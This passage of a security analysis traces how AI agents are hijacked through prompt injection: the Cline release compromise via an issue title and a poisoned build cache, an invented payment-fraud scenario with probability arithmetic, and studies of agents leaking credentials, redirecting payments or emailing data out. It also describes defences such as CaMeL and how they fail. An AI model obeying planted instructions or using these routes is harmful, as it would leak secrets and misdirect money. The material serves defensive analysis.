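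A company's internal review does not cover outside repositories. Developers can open unfamiliar projects in a separate environment that holds no company credentials. If a configuration file starts malware there, the malware has no company tokens to steal or publish with. The company can also open marketplace skills in this environment before saving a reviewed copy for its agents.

The company keeps an approved list of tool servers with each server's owner, address, permissions and description hash. Software must enforce the list, because SANDWORM_MODE added its server to the assistants' settings with the developer's own rights. If the developer's account can also edit the list, malware can add its server there too. The company should store the list where only administrators can change it, and block any server or description that does not match it.

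## A real attack traced link by link: the Cline release of February 2026

Pinned versions and approved lists protect companies that install software, but the company that publishes it also has to protect its publishing credentials. In February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. The theft most likely began with the title of a bug report, which an AI agent read. This weakness is well documented, but the thief's use of it is still an inference.

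### From a new workflow to an unauthorised release

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a public bug report or request. On 21 December 2025 they added a workflow, an automated GitHub job, that started Anthropic's Claude as an agent to sort each new issue and write a first response. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could trigger the agent, and it could run commands.

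The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness before the end of the month. On 1 January 2026, Khan used GitHub's private reporting channel and email to report that an attacker could use an issue title to reach the project's publishing credentials. Khan tried to contact the company three more times over the next five weeks but received only a ticket number. On 9 February, Khan published the attack path in *Clinejection* (2026). Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the workflow and began replacing its credentials.

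The next day someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases up to 9 February. But Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked.

At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, an unknown party used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version, and the only addition was an installation script that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security firm StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. About eight hours after the release, Cline published a clean version, marked 2.3.0 as deprecated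 and revoked the right token.

### Five links and the change that would have broken each

Khan's path to the credentials has four links. Cline's mistake with the token added a fifth.

| Link | What Cline trusted | What it offered an attacker | One change that would have broken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue title in the prompt | Text from any GitHub user | Influence over the agent | Let only trusted contributors start the agent |
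| Broad tool permissions | The agent's judgement about which commands to run | The ability to run code in Cline's build environment | Take away the command line and the tools that write files |
| Shared build cache | Saved files that a less privileged job could have written | A way into the nightly release job | Build releases without the cache |
| Test-release credentials | Tokens in the nightly job that also covered production | The power to publish official versions | Publish test releases under separate names, with tokens that cover nothing else |
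| Token still active | A management page that did not list the exposed token | Eight more days in which to publish | Try the old token and confirm that it fails |

The workflow copied the issue title straight into the agent's prompt, which mixed a stranger's text with the developers' instructions. Cline could have prevented this by limiting the agent to trusted contributors, but the agent's purpose was to sort issues from strangers. Removing tools would have disrupted its work less. Khan advised Cline to let the agent only read files and make the few GitHub calls it needed. A hostile title could then still have caused a bad reply or a wrong label, but it could not have made the agent run an outsider's program.

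Khan tested the first two links on a copy of the repository, using Claude Opus 4.5. The model followed the planted instruction in every attempt. Once it ran outside software, it had no chance to inspect what that software did.

A permission review would most easily miss the third link. The agent's job could read the source code and write to issues but could not change the code. The only secret directly exposed to it was a key for Anthropic's service. However, GitHub caches files so that later jobs do not have to download them again, and jobs on a project's main branch share this cache. Cline's nightly release job loaded software components from the cache and also held the publishing tokens. Anyone who could run code in the agent's job could therefore leave altered files for the release job to load.

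Neither job had to call the other or log in to it, so a map of authority that shows only calls and logins would have no arrow between them.

The fourth link depended on how the marketplaces handle tokens. Cline's tokens for nightly releases, which are test versions, could also publish production releases, even though the two sets of tokens looked separate. OpenVSX and Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace tie a token to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for test and production extensions. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline published both kinds of release in the same package.

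Cline told Khan that it had reduced the exposure by requiring a maintainer's approval in its production release process. But anyone holding the token could publish to npm without going through that process.

At the fifth link, Cline checked npm's page of organisation-level tokens, saw none active and concluded that the old token was gone. But that page did not show the exposed token. After replacing a credential, Cline's staff must now test the credential itself instead of relying on a dashboard.

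Cline published most of its releases through trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from an approved build system that proves its identity with a short-lived token. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, concluded from the registry's records that Cline had turned this on but had not turned off publishing with ordinary tokens. If Cline had turned off ordinary tokens, the stolen token could not have published anything, even if nobody revoked it.

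The changes at the first three links would have helped only if the thief took Khan's route. Revoking the right token would have prevented the February release no matter how the thief got it.

### What connects the issue to the stolen token

Cline confirms that the weakness existed and that an unauthorised party published version 2.3.0 with an exposed npm token. The account of what happened in between rests on three pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive.

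The first comes from a public archive of GitHub activity, from which Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue. An unknown account, with a name imitating that of GitHub's automation account, had opened the issue on the real Cline project on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's disclosure. The issue's title contained an injected instruction much like the ones Khan had tested. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

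Khan had run those tests in a public copy of the repository, where anyone could read them from 2 January. Bargury therefore thinks the attacker found the method by watching Khan's GitHub activity. Khan denied owning the account, and Bargury accepts the denial.

So someone did try the attack on the real project. The archived issue cannot show what the agent did after reading it, and neither Bargury's report nor Cline's post-mortem includes a log of the agent obeying the instruction.

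The second piece of evidence is a series of failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February. Khan recognised an unusual feature of these failures as a trace of a cache-tampering tool. Khan had written and published the tool, so anyone could have used it. Cline later credited Khan with identifying signs of compromise in these jobs. This makes tampering likely, but the failures do not prove that a token left the system.

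The third is the anonymous email of 10 February, which suggests that someone already held credentials by then. The npm token turned out to be valid. The sender's claim about OpenVSX was probably wrong, since Cline says it had successfully replaced the OpenVSX token the day before.

The dates are consistent with Khan's route, which is the best available explanation for the theft. The account was still opening and closing test issues on 31 January, the day the suspicious failures began, and the email came ten days later. But for seven weeks any GitHub user could have started the agent, so a different person may have used the same weakness. The token could also have leaked in some other way.

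Cline's post-mortem describes the steps from the issue title to the release job as things an attacker "could" do. It then reports that Cline failed to revoke the exposed token and that a third party used it. It does not describe an investigation that traced the token from the release job to the thief, so it does not establish how the thief got the token.

The identity of the publisher is even less certain. Bargury states with "HIGH confidence" that the account behind the January issue stole the credentials and later published the false version. But a table in the investigation's working record, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), lists the publishing claim as low confidence, with a note that there is no direct evidence for it. The account's last recorded action was on 31 January, and the registry shows only that the release came from Cline's own publishing account.

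The same transcript gives a reason to be cautious about confidence labels. Bargury investigated using an AI tool, whose draft gave "medium" confidence that the hostile account belonged to Khan. The rating changed only after Khan's denial.

Khan's position also became firmer. The original disclosure called the first point of entry "unclear", though it named the issue-sorting job as the most obvious path. In a later update, quoted in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan wrote that a different actor had found the tests and used them to obtain the credentials. The January issue is good evidence that another actor found the tests, but weaker evidence that this actor used them to obtain the credentials.

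The classification of this case depends on how the thief got the token, which is uncertain. If the thief used Khan's route, the injected title and the conventional theft depended on each other, and this was a combined attack on a real product. If the token leaked another way, the February release was an ordinary supply-chain attack on a company that happened to have a vulnerable agent.

### Eight hours and about 4,000 downloads

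Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0 before Cline deprecated it. Plate reports 418,545 downloads of the package in the 30 days to 17 February, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours, so 4,000 is close to the package's normal traffic. The figure does not show how many people were affected, because one person may install a package several times and automated build systems also download packages.

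The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which is some evidence that the attack affected real machines.

The harm appears to have been small. Plate found that the false release neither installed nor started OpenClaw's background service, judged the impact low and wrote that the attack had "more the character of a prank". Likhith warned that OpenClaw, once running, can execute commands, read credentials and stay active in the background, which would make it valuable to an intruder. The same installation script could just as easily have installed malware.

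Cline's post-mortem says flatly that nobody accessed user data, but the checks it lists cover releases and source code, not the computers of people who installed the package. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says more cautiously that Cline found no evidence of user-data exposure.

The false release reached only users of the command-line program. Cline's editor extensions, which had passed five million installations, were unaffected. The same nightly jobs could access the extensions' publishing tokens, but Cline replaced those correctly on 9 February. If it had made its mistake with one of those tokens instead, a false release could have reached far more people.

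Customers could have protected themselves from version 2.3.0 without knowing anything about Cline's agent. Waiting two days before installing new package versions would have let them skip it, and blocking installation scripts would have kept OpenClaw off their machines. Checking for missing provenance would also have flagged the release, because it had none, unlike the earlier releases that Likhith examined.

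### Why popular accounts sound more certain

Khan had published a complete path from an issue title to a publishing token, and a week later somebody used a publishing token. Many accounts understandably combined the two events into one story, but didn't say that the connection was an inference.

The title of grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) contains two such steps. It counts downloads as compromised machines and presents the GitHub issue as the proven cause. The article also presents every stage of the theft as fact, in support of a security product that grith was about to launch. LWN (2026), a news site for Linux and open-source software, passed on the account under the same title and wrote of 4,000 installations.

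The Hacker News first described Khan's path as a possibility and then wrote that "this is exactly what happened". The same article says nobody knows who was behind the breach. The use of a stolen token supports the last step of the path but cannot confirm the earlier ones.

Cline removed the vulnerable workflow within half an hour of the disclosure on 9 February, but the old token remained. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) incorrectly says that an unknown actor exploited "the same flaw" eight days after the disclosure. A defender reading that account might wrongly conclude that Cline should have fixed its workflow faster.

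grith also writes that Cline discovered its mistake with the token on 11 February and replaced the credentials again. The messages that Khan published show the opposite. On 11 February Cline was assuring Khan that no old token worked, and it sent a correction only on 17 February, after the false release. A company that reads grith's version would miss the most useful part of the episode, which is that Cline had received a specific warning, checked and reached the wrong answer.

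### Reaching secrets through a shared resource

Someone reviewing only Cline's agent might have approved it, because it could not change the source code and had no publishing tokens. The danger came from a cache that the agent could write to and that a more privileged job later read.

The TanStack attackers also reached a release process through a shared cache, but without manipulating a model, so the weakness does not depend on AI. Adding an agent gave outsiders another way to exploit it, using only a sentence in an issue. Cline writes that such an arrangement is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands.

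Similar connections exist outside software development. Suppose a company lets an agent tidy spreadsheets in a shared folder, and a payroll program loads its list of bank accounts from the same folder each month. The agent has no payroll rights, but anyone who can steer it may be able to redirect salaries. To find such routes, a reviewer lists everything an agent can write to, including caches, folders, stored build files and database tables. The reviewer then identifies which other programs read each one and what those programs are allowed to do, and adds each connection to the map as an arrow.

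Many projects now have agents in a position like Cline's. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 GitHub workflow files that referred to Anthropic's Claude action in September 2026, along with 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 for Google's Gemini. A workflow that refers to one of these agents is not necessarily vulnerable, because settings differ between projects.

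The researchers also ran 11 attack scenarios in real, temporary repositories, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They tested only workflows that start without a person's approval. Each provider's agent failed to resist at least one serious attack in the configurations the researchers tested.

They report that leading models increasingly resist hostile text in issues and in descriptions of proposed code changes, so a newer model might have refused the instruction of 28 January. But an outsider's proposed change can include a configuration file for the agent. In several of the successful attacks, the agent loaded this file as trusted instructions before it reviewed the change. A model that ignores a hostile issue title may still follow a similar request in such a file.

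For this reason, a better model would not have made the other repairs unnecessary. Cline removed its issue-sorting agent entirely and says any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no command line. It also removed caches from every job that handles publishing credentials. Other companies can copy this change without giving up their agents, though their release builds will be slightly slower.

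## Worked scenario: a stolen staff account and a poisoned supplier record

The evidence in Cline's case does not establish how the thief got the publishing token. This section uses an invented company, with illustrative numbers throughout, so that a defender can follow an attack from start to finish without such a gap and put a number on each step.

A wholesaler of kitchen equipment pays about 300 suppliers. Its payments assistant, an AI agent, reads each invoice, retrieves the supplier's record from an internal directory and prepares a bank payment. The record holds the supplier's account number and a notes field for details such as delivery terms. Payments go out in a nightly batch, which a finance clerk has time to read through on only about half of all days.

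A few contractors keep the supplier directory up to date. They can edit its records but have no access to the payment system. An attacker steals one contractor's login, opens the record of a packaging firm and adds a note directing the assistant to send the firm's next payment to a different account. The firm's invoice for £18,400 arrives a week later. The assistant retrieves the record, follows the note and prepares the payment, which goes out in a batch that nobody reads.

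Criminals have already tried something similar from outside. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security firm Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The senders emailed false invoices for around $88,000 to financial controllers and added text meant for any AI agent that read the message. Sending such text doesn't prove that an agent acted on it. The senders were also strangers, a disadvantage that the wholesaler's attacker doesn't have.

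### What the login adds to the note

The assistant has reason to trust the directory. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put hostile text in three places that agents read during simulated office work. On average, it succeeded most often in the agent's own skill files, less often in emails from trusted senders and least often on web pages. In one agent, however, email worked better than skill files. The researchers did not test a supplier directory, but like a skill file, it is internal material that people rely on without rereading.

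The login also gives the note a plausible author. In one set of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, files in the agent's workspace named its colleagues, and hostile emails under those names got it to leak all 40 planted secrets. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles, it leaked 19. Rank mattered less than whether the request suited the sender. A message from the treasurer worked, although one from the more senior chief financial officer did not. In this scenario, a note about payment details suits a contractor who updates supplier records every day.

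Finally, if the first note fails, the attacker can use the contractor's account to reword it before the next invoice. Repeated edits look like ordinary work because the contractor is employed to edit records, whereas each new email from a stranger might make someone suspicious.

### What the note adds to the login

The contractor's account cannot make payments. The attacker gets around this by using the note to act through the assistant, which has permissions the contractor lacks.

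*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this kind of borrowing can happen on Clawith, an open-source platform for office agents. A private agent held a memo about a company takeover, marked for management only. Ordinary staff could not contact that agent, but the assistant in their group chat could. An automated attacker, posting as an ordinary member, asked the assistant for the memo, and the assistant refused. In its fourth message, the attacker claimed that the project lead had approved the request, and the assistant accepted this. After the fifth message, the assistant asked the private agent for the details without mentioning who wanted them, then posted all of them to the group. The researchers chose this run as an illustration. In their main evaluation, only one of 12 runs with the same goal succeeded.

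Planted text can also remain after the attacker's login stops working. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes a hypothetical case in which an insider adds a hostile tool server to a tool catalogue that a company's finance agents share. The chief financial officer's assistant accepts only that officer's login, but it picks up the new tool automatically and sends its conversations to the insider. The tool still works weeks later, after the insider has left and lost access to the company's systems. At the wholesaler, resetting the contractor's password would lock the attacker out of the directory but would not remove the note.

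### Multiplying the chances

Suppose that 10,000 wholesalers exactly like this one operate for a year.

| Step | Chance, once the earlier steps have happened | Companies still affected |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker steals a contractor's account | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| The account can edit the supplier record | 0.5 | 500 |
| The assistant retrieves the edited record | 0.6 | 300 |
| The model follows the inserted instruction | 0.3 | 90 |
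| The payment goes out with nobody checking it | 0.5 | 45 |

The third chance is below 1 because the assistant sometimes takes the account number from the invoice or the previous payment instead. The chance of the whole attack is the product of the five:

0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0045

The wholesaler can now compare two controls. A filter that inspects retrieved text and cuts the model's chance of following the instruction from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the product to 0.0015. Independent approval, in which a second person confirms the account number with the supplier, might cut the last probability from 0.5 to 0.05, which would lower the product to 0.00045.

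The filter removes two-thirds of the risk and approval removes nine-tenths, whatever the other numbers are. If attackers stole accounts twice as often, all three products would double and the comparison would stay the same. This is useful because the rate of account theft is the hardest number to find. CYFIRMA concludes that the data available to it cannot show what share of organisations with similar AI connections have been breached.

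### Five tries, and a false number

The comparison does change if the attacker tries more than once. When each try succeeds with chance p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the attacker tries five times, the chance of at least one success at the model stage rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, without the filter, and from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, with it. The filter now cuts the risk at this stage by about half, rather than by two-thirds. If the assistant retrieves the record each time, the whole attack has a 0.0061 chance of success with the filter, which is higher than the 0.0045 chance for a single try without it.

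An attacker who can edit the record would do even better to leave the notes field alone and change the account number. The filter looks for instructions, so it would miss a false number. If the assistant relies on the number 90% of the time, the product is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0135, with or without the filter.

| What the attacker does | No added control | Filter | Independent approval |
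|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts one instruction | 0.0045 | 0.0015 | 0.00045 |
| Tries five instructions | 0.0125 | 0.0061 | 0.0012 |
| Changes the account number | 0.0135 | 0.0135 | 0.00135 |

So the filter works best against the attack this intruder has the least reason to choose. Checking the bank account number has a better chance of catching the fraud. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* passes on advice to look for suppliers that share a bank account, which could expose an attacker who put the same number into several records.

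Approval cuts the risk tenfold in every row because it comes after the model. The middle row assumes that the approver sees only the first false payment the model prepares. Further tries would help the attacker less at the approval step than at the model step, because an approver who rejects a strange payment is likely to ask questions, while the model may ignore a strange note without triggering an alert.

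Zhou and colleagues ran a test close to this scenario on an open-source banking assistant. In one run, a note on an invoice led the assistant to choose the attacker as payee instead of the real supplier. The assistant then asked the user to confirm, as its system prompt required, and the run ended there. None of the 12 runs in the main evaluation completed a payment. But the test included no reply to the request for confirmation, so it shows only that the assistant did not pay without asking, not how often a hurried clerk would have said yes.

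The wholesaler cannot rely on its bank to catch a fraudulent payment that the clerk misses. Wells Fargo's *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape* warns that a fraudulent payment authorised by an employee can look just like a regular one. Digital signatures do not solve this either. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of Google's protocol for payments by agents, points out that signed mandates protect how a payment is executed but not the reasoning that led to it, so a valid payment can still differ from what the user wanted.

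*A2AS* (2025) describes an invoice assistant much like the wholesaler's. It assumes that employees cannot verify every invoice when volumes are high, and suggests requiring human confirmation for sensitive values such as bank accounts. The wholesaler could ask for approval only when an account number differs from the one it last used to pay that supplier.

### Why each chance must be conditional

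Multiplying works only if each number is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. For two steps, A and B, the rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The vertical bar means "given that". For a longer chain, the third chance is conditional on both A and B, and so on.

The second row of the first table should hold the share of stolen accounts that can edit supplier records, which may be higher than the share among all contractors. A thief who wants to redirect a payment targets people whose job titles mention suppliers, so half of the stolen accounts may be able to edit the record even if only one in ten of the wholesaler's contractors can. In that case, the right number is 0.5. An analyst who entered 0.1 would get a product of 0.0009 and understate the risk by a factor of five.

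The last probability has the same problem. The clerk skips about half of the batches over a year, but if the attacker times the false record for the end of the quarter, when the clerk is busiest, the chance that nobody checks it might be 0.9.

Adding a control can also change the other probabilities. If the clerk hears that a filter now protects the assistant and starts skipping 80% of batches, the product with the filter is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0024, instead of the 0.0015 the company expected.

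### Shared causes

The figure of 0.05 for approval assumes that the attacker cannot influence the approver. Suppose the approver sometimes skips the call to the supplier and asks the contractor over the company chat whether the new account number is right. If the stolen login also opens the chat, the attacker answers yes. Say this happens in one theft out of five and always works. The chance that a false payment passes is then:

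0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

The probability of the whole attack is now 0.0022, almost five times what the company calculated. The theft is a shared cause because it lets the attacker both enter the false record and defeat the check on it.

When companies automate, they can accidentally give separate controls a shared cause of failure. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving one AI access to email, procurement, accounting and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. Four checks that used to need four people may then fail together.

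A second agent that checks the first can be misled in the same way. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes a test case in which an agent has to find fraudulent invoices by comparing account numbers. A poisoned internal note gives an innocent explanation for the mismatches, so that the agent will leave them out of its report. At the wholesaler, the intruder could use the contractor's account to plant such an explanation beside the false number. Multiplying the two agents' failure rates would greatly understate the chance that both fail, because both read what the same intruder wrote.

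Shared causes affect repeated tries too. The 0.3 might mean that any model obeys such a note about 30% of the time, in which case the chance that at least one of five tries works is 0.83. Or it might mean that three models in ten always obey and the rest never do, in which case the chance is still 0.3 after five tries. Attackers also learn from failure, so 0.83 could instead be too low. In the Clawith run, the assistant kept asking for proof of clearance, and the attacker's next message supplied false proof.

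### Alternative routes

The product describes only one way of losing the money. ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) reports that an Australian construction firm paid an AU$900,000 invoice in 2024 after criminals compromised a supplier's system and changed the account details. The invoice came from the supplier's genuine email address, and the criminals did not need a login at the construction firm. The firm's bank recovered most of the money.

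If an agent at the wholesaler has permission to edit records, an attacker could falsify a supplier record by sending an email, without a stolen account. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes an agent that read an emailed request to update someone's bank account and typed the new number into a company spreadsheet without verifying the sender.

Suppose that all such routes together have a chance of 0.006 a year and are independent of the first. The chance of losing money by at least one of them is:

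1 − (1 − 0.0045) × (1 − 0.006) = 0.0105

The filter still cuts the risk from the first route to 0.0015, but the total risk falls only to 0.0075, a reduction of a little over a quarter rather than the two-thirds it seemed to provide. Approval does better because every route ends in a payment. If it cuts the risk from each route tenfold, the total is about 0.001.

This formula does not work for routes that share a step. The inserted instruction and the false account number both start with the same stolen login, so treating them as independent would partly count the same thefts twice. In *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Singhal and Ou (2011) instead proposed graphing all the step-by-step paths an attacker could take into a network and carrying the likelihoods through the whole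 graph. The wholesaler could draw such a graph from its map of authority, but it would still have to supply a conditional probability for every arrow.

### The same attack in reverse

The attacker can also begin with poisoned data. Suppose an outsider sends the wholesaler a product brochure containing a planted instruction, and someone files it where a general office AI assistant can search it. Weeks later, an employee asks about the product. The assistant retrieves the brochure, follows the instruction and sends the outsider a contractor's password left in a shared document. The outsider logs in and changes the packaging firm's account number.

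Give the new steps these chances: an outsider plants such a document during the year, 0.5; the assistant retrieves it, 0.6; the model gives away a working password, 0.1. Their product is 0.03, which takes the place of the 0.10 for ordinary theft. The remaining steps are the same as before, with a false number instead of an instruction:

0.03 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.00405

In this order, the filter can detect the attack because the brochure contains an instruction. If it again stops two-thirds of such attempts, the chance falls to 0.00135. A company that judged the filter only by its failure against the false account number might not have bought it.

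Zhou and colleagues found that a credential can leak this way. They connected the coding agent Letta Code to a private code repository, where it answered requests in issue threads. In 6 of 12 runs, an attacker who could post in those threads got it to reveal one of four protected credential items, even though its instructions prohibited disclosing credentials. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and the attacker was already a collaborator on the repository, so the result does not apply directly to a brochure sent by a stranger. AgentCorruption followed the same order, from a chat message to stolen credentials to poisoned memories.

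CYFIRMA's trust graph shows credentials both as the proof of identity that lets someone in and as something an attacker steals. Credentials stolen in one attack can therefore be used to start another. If the wholesaler corrects the account number and changes the contractor's password but leaves the brochure in its files, the assistant may reveal the new password the next time someone asks about the product.

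## Choosing controls that break the chain

The wholesaler compared only two controls, a filter and independent approval, and the filter did nothing against a false account number. Other controls also vary in effectiveness, mostly because of what they rely on. Some work only while the model behaves well, but others still work after an attacker has fooled it because ordinary software or a person enforces them.

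| Control | What it relies on | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Training against injection | The model ignoring planted instructions | False facts; new kinds of attack |
| Filters on incoming text | A classifier recognising the attack | False facts; unfamiliar wording |
| Warnings in the system prompt | The model heeding the warning | Text that resembles routine work |
| Narrow permissions | Servers enforcing each grant | Harm within the grant |
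| Isolation | Software keeping untrusted text away from the plan, or the agent away from valuable systems | False data inside an approved plan |
| Limits on outgoing data | Software blocking unapproved destinations | Leaks through an approved service |
| Approval outside the model | A person checking the action against an independent source | Requests that the person approves without looking |

The first three rows depend on a model and the last four do not.

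### How well current models resist injection

Models have become much harder to inject. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test it covers. Opus 5 had already done well. The Decoder reports that attacks on an Opus 5 browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8.

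Suppose the wholesaler adopts such a model, and the chance that the model follows the planted note falls from 0.3 to 0.02. The chance of the whole attack then drops from 0.0045 to 0.0003. The chance of the attack with a false account number stays at 0.0135.

Resistance to prompt injection also does not stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen employee account and directly asks for something harmful. In coding and computer-use tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, according to its system card. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

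A single attack success rate for a model can mislead, because success depends on the setting and on how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat describes February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks worked on the first attempt and 78.6% had worked by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% within 25 attempts. It probably stayed lower because some test cases failed on every attempt while others succeeded quickly. A company therefore needs results from a setting like its own.

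Filters can help a lot, but their quality varies. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its older safeguards reduced the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten many filters, and that large-scale adaptive tests have found successful attacks on every frontier model they covered. A company should use the training and filters its supplier offers, but design the rest of the system as if both will sometimes fail.

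### Keeping the plan away from untrusted data

One way to do that is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything an outsider wrote. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper summarised by Willison (2025), recommends several designs of this kind. All of them deliberately give up the agent's ability to solve arbitrary tasks.

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model has tools but reads only the user's request, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Planted text could not choose the privileged model's actions in this design, but it could still corrupt the data those actions used. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, fixes that gap.

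Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles it in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program: fetch the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
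2. A purpose-built interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The privileged model never sees it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. The address came from the email, so it carries the email's tag.
5. Before sending, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and their tags. If the address is not on a trusted list, the policy can block the message or ask the user.

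Planted text in the email cannot add a sixth step, because the program is already written when the quarantined model reads the email. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. The text can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so CaMeL also needs the tags and policies.

At the wholesaler, the program might read an invoice, look up the supplier, take the account number from the record and prepare a payment. If it takes the number from the account field, the intruder's note has no effect. If the quarantined model searches the whole record, it might return the number in the note, but a policy could reject any number that came from the notes field. If the intruder changes the account field itself, the false number carries the same tag as a genuine one, so the policy accepts it. Provenance labels have the same weakness.

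### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

The main test of CaMeL is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. The CaMeL researchers wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that their approach "effectively solves" the benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the competing defence. *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL to its own test set-up, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

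The policies account for much of the loss in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed in AgentDojo's banking section. Many published figures for this loss were measured with the policies off, so a company that needs the policies can expect to lose more tasks than those figures suggest.

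Peters-Gill and colleagues ran one such test without policies, on 112 tasks in which a coordinating agent gives work to four specialists. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models write better programs, so the loss may keep shrinking.

CaMeL's benefit is hard to measure on strong models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the researchers' AgentDojo tests even without CaMeL, which they attribute to the limits of the test rather than to the model's immunity. The better argument for CaMeL is its structure, because an instruction that never reaches the planner cannot change the plan, however well it is worded.

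### Where the separation can fail

That argument holds for one agent but not automatically for several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted text, in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

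The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes between agents. Their remedy gives each handover two channels, one for instructions and one for data, which the receiving planner cannot read. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. In tests across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the two channels. The translation agency has the same weakness wherever one agent's request to another includes text from a client's email.

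Agents that operate a computer screen are harder to protect. Their planner cannot see the screen, so it has to prepare for whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), such plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The paper's system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could steer it down a branch already in the plan, for example with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. Policies help less here because the same click might close a notice or delete a file.

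Other gaps concern what the planner trusts:

- *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that CaMeL trusts the user's first request. An intruder with a stolen login can write that request.
- In the deployments that *PACE* (2026) studies, the planner also reads descriptions that an attacker may have written. A tampered tool server could supply them.
- Brodt and colleagues describe delayed attacks, in which planted text leaves an instruction in the main conversation that takes effect only after a later message from the user. This gets around designs that fix a plan only for the current request.

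The tracking can also miss information that a program reveals by skipping a step. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL updates a value's tag only when a step that changes the value runs. Suppose a flag starts as "yes" and the program changes it to "no" if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the flag stays at "yes" without a secret tag, so a message that depends on the flag can reveal that the balance is high. Their own system tracks such cases, backed by a machine-checked proof, and two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. In both, the plan had explicitly marked untrusted data as trusted.

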